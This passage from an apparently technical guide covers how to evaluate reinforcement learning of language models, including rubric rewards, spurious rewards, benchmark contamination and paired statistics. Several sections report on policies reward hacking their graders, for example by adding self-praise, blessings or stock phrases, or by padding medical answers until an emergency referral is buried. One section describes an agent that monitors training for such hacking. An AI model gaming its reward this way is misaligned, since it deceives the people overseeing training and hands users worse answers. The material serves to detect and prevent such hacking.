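In one set of eight runs, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. Each run rewarded either particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or praise for the model's own answer. In six of the runs, the combined reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

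The researchers measured how the feature related to good answers during the first 60 steps and compared this with when hacking began. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
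| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | – | Did not begin |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Layout | – | Did not begin |

Hacking began sooner when the feature often accompanied good answers, perhaps because training reinforced both together, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it, and that hacking might have begun with more training. So a run without hacking doesn't prove that the grader has no exploitable bias.

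These experiments also show that a reference score can fail to reveal the damage. After training on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. The researchers suspect that the comparing model was also biased toward the hacked style. If so, a team that relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong model.

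Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searched the training records for the start of hacking without seeing the separate rubric score. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of those runs. A style can look harmless in one answer and suspicious only when early and late answers are compared. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

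### Changing the target during training

If a policy exploits a rubric because the reward uses the same criteria at every step, changing the criteria might make this harder. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many respects loses less.

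They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to prompts from separate benchmarks, using different rubrics. The stronger grader cost about 20 times as much, so it was affordable for occasional tests but not for training. The table shows the scores Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Field | Reward | Best reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
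|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the reference score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to train with criteria dropped, but a team needs a reference score to find the peak.

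The improvement in medicine may also be partly luck. With a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average late in training from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings averaged only 23.1. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from a single run.

### When the reference grader has the bias

Yang and colleagues read the falling reference score as a sign of reward hacking rather than a fault in the reference grader. They argue that a fixed bias would shift the grader's whole curve by a constant amount, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

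The argument holds for a bias that affects every answer equally. But graders often favour or penalize a style, and training can make that style more common. If a grader adds b to the score of any answer in the style, and a share s of the answers have it, then

average score = average quality + b × s

The bias b can stay fixed while s changes. In the following invented example, the policy learns to write its answers as lists.

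| | Step 200 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers written as lists | 10% | 80% |
| Training grader's average | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Reference grader's average | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| True quality if the training grader overrates lists by 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| True quality if the reference grader underrates lists by 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The two curves alone can't show whether the policy hacked its training grader and got worse, or whether it improved in a style that the reference grader marks down.

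Real training runs show that the error of a fixed scoring rule can change as the model's outputs change. The bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted stayed the same throughout a run, yet the gap between the combined reward and the rubric score widened as more outputs earned it. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between the starting models' summaries, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the trained model.

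Yang and colleagues concede that their test can't rule out a reference grader whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers. Late in the ordinary runs, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. A grader's bias against lists is unlikely to explain this, so the policy probably did get worse. The evidence for hacking comes from reading the answers as much as from the two curves.

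A team can test its reference grader by having people judge answers from an early and a late checkpoint without knowing which is which. If the grader agrees with these judgments equally well at both checkpoints, and doesn't err more in one direction at the later one, its bias is less likely to have changed during training. The team can also rewrite late answers in a plain style without changing their content, then score them again. A large change in score would show that the grader is biased by style.

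A rise in both scores can also mislead if they measure almost the same thing. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, after checking their rubric against expert judgments. But part of the reward depended on how highly the search ranked passages containing the answer among the top three results. The reported gains of up to 6% and 6.7% were on two other measures of the top three results, so they suggest that training improved the search results it rewarded. A more independent test would measure whether people got better answers to their questions.

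### Choosing a checkpoint uses up the reference score

If a team uses its reference score to choose the best checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's score will be too high on average, because the team picked it partly for a score that chance had raised.

Suppose a team scores 30 equally good checkpoints, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about two points too high on average. With eight such runs, the team has 240 scores to choose from, and the best will be about 2.8 points too high. Scores of neighbouring checkpoints on the same prompts usually share some of their error, which reduces the effect. Yang and colleagues selected their "best" scores this way, so their averages over a fixed range of steps are a fairer comparison.

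Choosing a checkpoint by its reference score also favours checkpoints that the reference grader overrates, much as best-of-n sampling favours overrated answers. The selection pressure is much weaker than in training, because the team picks from only a few dozen checkpoints and never uses the reference grader's scores to update the model. The reference score is still useful for choosing a checkpoint, but it is no longer an independent test of the one chosen.

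The shop wanted experienced staff to mark at least 72% of replies correct, up from 62%. Suppose it saves ten checkpoints that would each get 67% right in the long run, and staff grade each one's replies to the 200 test emails. The sampling error in each score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 72% on average. The shop would appear to have met its target even though every checkpoint's long-run rate was five points below it.

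The shop therefore needs a third test, on emails it hasn't used to train the model or choose a checkpoint. It should score the starting model and the chosen checkpoint on those emails once and report the result. New emails remove the advantage of a lucky choice but not any bias in the grader, so it is better to change the grader too. A panel of models could choose the checkpoint, and staff could grade only the final comparison. That would take 400 human judgments, instead of 2,000 if staff graded all ten checkpoints. The shop could also choose by the self-internalization gap and keep the panel's score for the final test.

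If the result is disappointing and the shop tries another checkpoint, it has started using the third test to choose between checkpoints, so it needs a new set of emails.

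## What the model could do before training

The shop's final test measures the gain from training by subtracting the starting model's score from the chosen checkpoint's, so an error in the starting model's score distorts the gain as much as an error in the checkpoint's. If an awkward prompt makes the starting model score 49% on questions where a better prompt would give 64%, training can add 15 points just by teaching the model to cope with the prompt. Critics think something like this happened in an experiment in which a model improved even though its rewards were random.

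### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics. The usual reward for correct final answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, by 29.1 points, and a random reward raised it by 21.4 points. Rewarding only the answer's format, or rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label, also raised accuracy.

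These rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. Shao, Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to test training methods on several families. A team that tried a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gained 20 points on MATH-500 would have done no better than with a random reward.

### The dispute over the starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with figures from the models' makers and from standardized evaluations. They concluded that most of the papers had understated the starting scores so much that nobody could tell how much training had helped. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

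In *Spurious Rewards*, the starting model scored about 49% on MATH-500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reported 64.3% for the same model on the same problems. The table shows what would remain of each gain if 64.3% were the right starting point. It adds the gains from the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, which differ slightly from those first announced, to a starting score of 49.4%.

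| Reward | Gain first announced | Gain in the paper | Trained model's score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.6 | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Format only | 16.4 | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

About half of the gain from correct answers remains, compared with about 30% of the gain from random rewards and none of the gain from the format reward.

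But the last column compares scores from two test setups. A reader of the critique objected that a better setup might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, in which case the original gains would stand. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that ideally somebody would retest all the models in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They said their main point was that if a change of test settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether training improved the model's reasoning. The reader found that reasonable and settled on a milder verdict, that the papers had not provided enough evidence for confidence in their conclusions.

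Testing the starting model and the random-reward model in the same setup would show how much of the gain remains. The gain would be 6.5 points if the random-reward model scored about 71%, and the original 21.4 points if it scored about 86%. The retest would not show why a random reward had helped.

There is some indirect evidence that the better setup mainly helps the untrained model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that different teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. These models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the starting model. If the setup had raised trained models' scores as much as the untrained model's, a model trained on correct answers should have scored about 93%. The three teams used different data and methods, so these results can't settle what the random reward did.

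*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original researchers, reports that their results hold across several prompts. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, more than any standard prompt they tried and nearly as much as training with the random reward did.

### How random rewards can change a model

A random reward gives every policy the same expected reward, so an exact update would leave accuracy unchanged on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this fact to test several update rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two rules that follow expected reward closely, RLoo and REBEL, kept accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, raising it with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance choices) and lowering it with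 another.

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute their gains to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update moves the probability of each token. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example where the limit is 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability passes the upper limit, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it higher but still applies those that would push it down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier.

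Whether clipping helps depends on the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math models often write a solution as computer code, although they cannot run it, and these answers are right more often than their other answers. During training with spurious rewards, the share of code-style answers rose from 65% to over 90%. Clipping has nothing to strengthen in a model without a useful habit like this, which could explain why spurious rewards failed on other model families.

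Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checks, cites work arguing that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why they can help even when the starting model's training data did not include the test questions. Others think the gains come mainly from test questions in that data.

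### Test questions the model has already seen

MATH-500 had been on the internet for years when the Qwen2.5 models were trained on web text. To test whether the models had memorized it, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave them the first 60% of each problem and had them complete the rest. The table shows the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduced exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
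|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It had probably memorized them, because the missing text usually contains information needed to solve the problem. The model completed none of the problems on the two newest tests.

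Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen2.5 retrieve remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis. To test the idea, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps. The answers had many decimal places, so the model almost never got one exactly right. They therefore gave partial credit to an answer a when the correct value was b:

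reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

If the correct value is 200, an answer of 200.5 receives a reward of about 0.75 and an answer of 210 receives about 0.48. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

The researchers conclude that memorisation, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Long arithmetic problems are not only newer than competition problems but also different in kind, and a habit of writing code may help less with them. The clipping explanation also predicts little gain here, because the researchers found the model was typically less sure of its next token on the 10-step problems.

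New problems of the same kind make a fairer test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The next table shows the gains in points over Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the three trained models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested.

| Trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
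| SimpleRL-Zoo | +12.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| LIMR | +12.2 | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | +15.1 | +7.3 | +0.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two AIME years to overfitting. Memorised questions or harder problems in 2025 could also explain it, and each AIME test has only 30 questions. Whatever the cause, the results in the first two columns gave no reason to expect those in the third.

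Subtracting the starting score does not remove the effect of memorised questions, because training can make a model better at recalling them. A team should therefore test on material written after the starting model's training data was collected, or on material that was never public. The shop's emails are private, so they are probably safe to test on. A team that has to use a public benchmark can run the 60% test on its starting model before training.

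### Giving the starting model a fair test

The starting model and the trained model should receive the same questions with the same prompt, sampling settings and output limit, and the same program should extract their answers. A difference in any one of these can raise the score by itself. Even with identical settings, an output limit that is too low cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer, so a model that has learned to write shorter solutions can appear to have improved at mathematics. In the small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the same answers scored between 9% and 38% depending on how the program looked for the final number.

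A test with identical settings can still favour one of the models. Many starting models are base models, which have learned only to continue text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer correctly at all. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model may produce a wrong answer as a plausible continuation of the question. A low score therefore does not show that the model cannot solve the problem.

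A common source of unfairness is the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the official template sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 base models. They compared later scores with the starting model's best score without the template and concluded that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models that have already learned to follow instructions do worse without a template, so no single layout suits both kinds of model.

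A team can deal with this by testing both models under both layouts. The shop could likewise test both models with two prompts. Its original prompt contains only an instruction to reply to the customer. Suppose a staff member writes a better one that explains that the 30-day limit does not apply to faulty goods and includes three good replies as examples. The invented figures are the shares of replies that staff mark correct.

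| Prompt | Starting model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 73% | +11 |
| Improved | 70% | 74% | +4 |

If the shop has been using the original prompt, its customers will notice an improvement of 11 or 12 points. But a new prompt alone would have provided eight of them. Training added the four-point difference between the two models at their best, which may not be worth the cost of the run.

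The shop should write the improved prompt using the emails reserved for development, not the test emails. It should also put about as much effort into the starting model as into the trained one. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, gives an example from the classification of items in networks such as citation records. He gave each of several low-compute methods 50 attempts at finding good settings, chose among them without using the test data, and compared the results with published scores for systems based on language models. One low-compute method came within three points of the published score, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. The published score was still significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where he could test the difference, so a fair baseline reduced many gains but did not eliminate them.

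### One try or many

The usual score counts how often a model is right on a single try. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries gets little credit for it, although the ability is partly there. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. In the following invented example, the starting model has a 25% chance on each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. The trained model has an 80% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

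| Tries per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 4 | 55% | 60% |
| 8 | 72% | 60% |
| 64 | 80% | 60% |

Training more than doubled the single-try score, but the trained model can no longer solve 20 problems that the starting model sometimes solved.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than their base models when given one try at a problem, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers could add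 them.

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k, especially when k is large. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore had a language model judge whether the reasoning, as well as the answer, was correct. They argue that training encourages correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The possibility of lucky guesses is a good reason to doubt high pass@k scores on benchmarks with short numerical answers, but a weaker one for programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

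Other results suggest that the limit is not fixed. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the new arithmetic problems rose above the best of 16 tries by the starting model, though Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base model if training presents problems in a suitable order. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss at up to ten tries, but that may be too few tries to reveal a loss. DeepScaleR, the strongest small model they tested, gained 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one try but only 0.2 with ten.

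For most products the argument matters little. The shop sends each customer one reply, so the single-try score is the right measure, and making the model reliable at something it could already do is a real improvement. The many-try score matters when a team claims its training taught the model something new. It also matters when a program can pick the correct answer out of many, because training might then make the whole system worse.

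### Control runs

A fair test of the starting model shows how much better the trained model is, but not which part of training made the difference. A team can investigate that by training a second copy of the starting model on a reward that contains no information about quality, keeping everything else the same. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls.

In that study, training with correct rewards raised the model's score by 7.7 points more than training with random rewards (29.1 versus 21.4). This difference doesn't depend on whether the starting model's true score was 49% or 64%, because both trained copies started from the same model and were scored on the same test. It is the best estimate in the study of how much the information in the reward contributed.

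The gain in a control run can be very large. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, another open model, with rewards decided by coin tosses. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The starting score was evidently a poor guide to what the model could do. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a team can't skip the control just because its model isn't from the Qwen family.

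A format-only control measures how much of the gain came from learning to present answers as the grader expects. The shop could reward one copy of its model only for greeting the customer and acknowledging the problem. If staff marked that copy's replies correct almost as often as the fully trained model's, the rest of the rubric would have contributed little. The team should score the control throughout training, because a format-only reward can eventually destroy accuracy, and a comparison made after that would overstate what the rest of the rubric contributed.

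A control run takes about as much compute as the training it checks, so it helps to know when one is most needed. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined several surprising claims, including that one training example can replace a whole dataset and that rewards need not be accurate. Many of these results appeared only when the starting model already had a high pass@k on the task. Otherwise, the unusual methods taught the model little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. A team whose starting model often succeeds within a few tries therefore has the most reason to run a control. One control may not be enough, because GRPO can raise or lower accuracy under a random reward, depending on the seed.

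### Small tests and random variation

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and saw scores on this test vary by up to 15 points between random seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computers moved its score by up to 8 points.

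Some published gains disappeared when researchers repeated the tests. The OpenRS team had reported that its three small models gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Averaged over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Their starting model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests with only 30 questions. Repeated runs reduce the variation from random wording in the model's answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions. For a model that scores about 30%, that choice can contribute a further standard error of up to about 8 points.

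Podstawski warns that a non-significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. If a 30-question test shows no significant gain, the team has learned very little about whether training worked.

### Comparing the models task by task

A team can learn more from its existing tasks by checking how the result on each one changed. Suppose both models attempt the same 500 tasks, with the following results.

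| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Starting model wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 320 | 180 | 500 |

The score rises from 60% to 64%. If the team treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.1 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10. On this reading, training may have made the model worse. But the two models faced the same tasks, and 400 of those tasks had the same result both times. Only the 60 that turned right and the 40 that turned wrong say anything about the difference. With n tasks in all, the paired standard error is

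√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √99.2 ÷ 500 ≈ 2.0 points

The interval is now about 0.1 to 7.9, which just excludes zero. This is still weak evidence, because if 59 tasks had gone from wrong to right and 41 from right to wrong, the interval would have been about −0.3 to 7.5, which includes zero.

Pairing helps most when training leaves most results unchanged. If 110 tasks had gone from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong, the gain would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from about −1.5 to 9.5 points.

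The shop can apply this to its first training run, where the fall from 124 to 108 correct replies out of 200 could have been chance. Suppose its records show that 14 replies went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The paired interval for the change then runs from about −14.4 to −1.6 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The 30 replies that got worse are the ones to read first.

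Even a paired interval describes only the one trained model the team tested. Training again with a different seed would produce a different model. Suppose the team with the 500 tasks trains five times and gets gains of 6, 4, 3, 1 and −1 points. The average is 2.6, and an interval based on the variation between runs goes from about −0.8 to 6.0, even if the team treats the 500 tasks as fixed. The run that gained 4 points was slightly lucky, which the team could not have known without the other four runs.

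## Gains on the criteria that make answers worse

A team can precisely measure a gain on the wrong criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with their strong grader, the training reward and the score from their panel of three leading models rose together, but both scores came from the same rubrics.

### The same panel with and without the rubric

The researchers had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with the starting model's, to look for faults that the rubrics did not cover. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

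| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

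Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because the rubrics leave out many of the ways an answer can mislead or ramble, which are harder to list than the facts it should contain. They sorted about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which an answer can often meet by telling the reader to see a doctor.

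When the model's answers to a prompt met more of the content criteria, they also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false barely changed, which suggests that the answers contained more errors largely because they contained more claims. The analysis is correlational, though.

A stronger training grader still helped. In the medical runs, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

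### A rising score and a buried decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal using different criteria rather than none. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and tested it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

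Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so a change of grader cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. This happened in all three training runs, and appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5, in a model with twice as many parameters. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and tested it every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness had happened by step 50.

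One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two clinician criteria for the case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care, so an answer can fail even if it contains the right advice.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the weighted sum, which can give the same reward to answers that meet quite different criteria. An answer that misses the most important criterion can therefore make up the points by meeting others.

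Suppose the shop grades replies about the broken kettle on ten criteria worth 0.1 each, in three groups:

- **The claim:** acknowledges the fault, recognizes that the 30-day limit does not apply, states the remedy.
- **The next step:** asks for a photograph, explains how to send it, says when the shop will answer.
- **Extra help:** says to stop using the kettle, gives a phone number, links to a care guide, suggests keeping the packaging.

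A short reply settles the claim and explains the next step. A long reply acknowledges the fault but applies the 30-day limit. It also asks for a photograph, explains how to send it and includes all the extra help.

| Group | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| The next step | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Extra help | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Reward if every criterion counts | 0.6 | 0.7 |
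| Reward if only complete groups count | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum gives the long reply a higher reward although it gets the claim wrong. Counting only complete groups reverses the order.

Grouping also gives the policy little reward for meeting one easy criterion when it usually fails the others in the group. Learning to acknowledge the fault always adds 0.1 under the sum, but under grouping it adds 0.3 × p², where p is the probability that the reply meets each of the other two criteria about the claim, assuming they are independent. The gain is 0.003 if p is 0.1 and 0.243 if p is 0.9.

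A reply can still earn all the points for a group of easy criteria, because the reward adds the groups' scores together. The long reply, for example, earned 0.4 for extra help that the customer never requested.

Other designs let a failure on the essential criteria override the rest of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, applies a similar rule to instructions for a cutting machine. Instructions that make the tool collide with the part score zero, however close the resulting shape is to the reference. In the kettle example, applying such a rule to the claim would have given the long reply a score of zero.

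### Regrouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models with several versions of the reward. The table gives the medical results for Qwen3-4B. "Rewritten groups" is the paper's own design with failure clauses, which restates each group of criteria as a short paragraph.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
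| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, medium KL penalty | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Rewritten groups, medium KL penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

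Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Rewriting the groups recovered slightly more and gave the highest coverage in the table, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the starting model's. Part of the starting model's lead comes from cautious answers that leave out much of what the questions call for, which is why its coverage is so low.

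Changing the weights did not help. After the researchers tripled the weight of the most important criteria and removed credit for formatting and duplicates, appropriateness was 25.3. This suggests that the shop's weight of 6 for correct handling of the claim may not be enough.

The researchers conclude that length did not cause the drop in appropriateness, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. The two trained models that kept appropriateness above 45 wrote between 4,100 and 4,900 characters. The KL penalty had also kept them closer to the starting model in other ways, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the recovery came from length.

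Under the weighted sum, the strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage. With the medium penalty, the rewritten groups did much better than the weighted sum on both measures. A team willing to accept a smaller gain in coverage would probably prefer the rewritten groups with the medium penalty to either reward without a penalty.

A model trained to imitate answers from the dataset, each the best of six by rubric score, did even better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3, with coverage about as high as the rewritten groups gave. The same criteria had helped choose those answers, so a rubric can evidently be useful for picking among good answers yet harmful as a target for reinforcement learning. The imitation model's scores fell on other tests, including one of medical knowledge.

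### Where rubric training helped

The medical results do not carry over to every task. The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing with the weighted sum, then had two graders compare their answers with the starting model's without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the starting model, excluding ties and pairs where the grader's verdict depended on the order of the answers.

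| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both graders preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. The result was almost unanimous in writing, but GPT-5.6-luna's preference in dialogue was slight. The researchers also measured appropriateness across the four fields with a shorter general list of criteria, and it rose by 16 points in writing. They do not know why, but trained writing models may work new material into a piece instead of adding it at the end.

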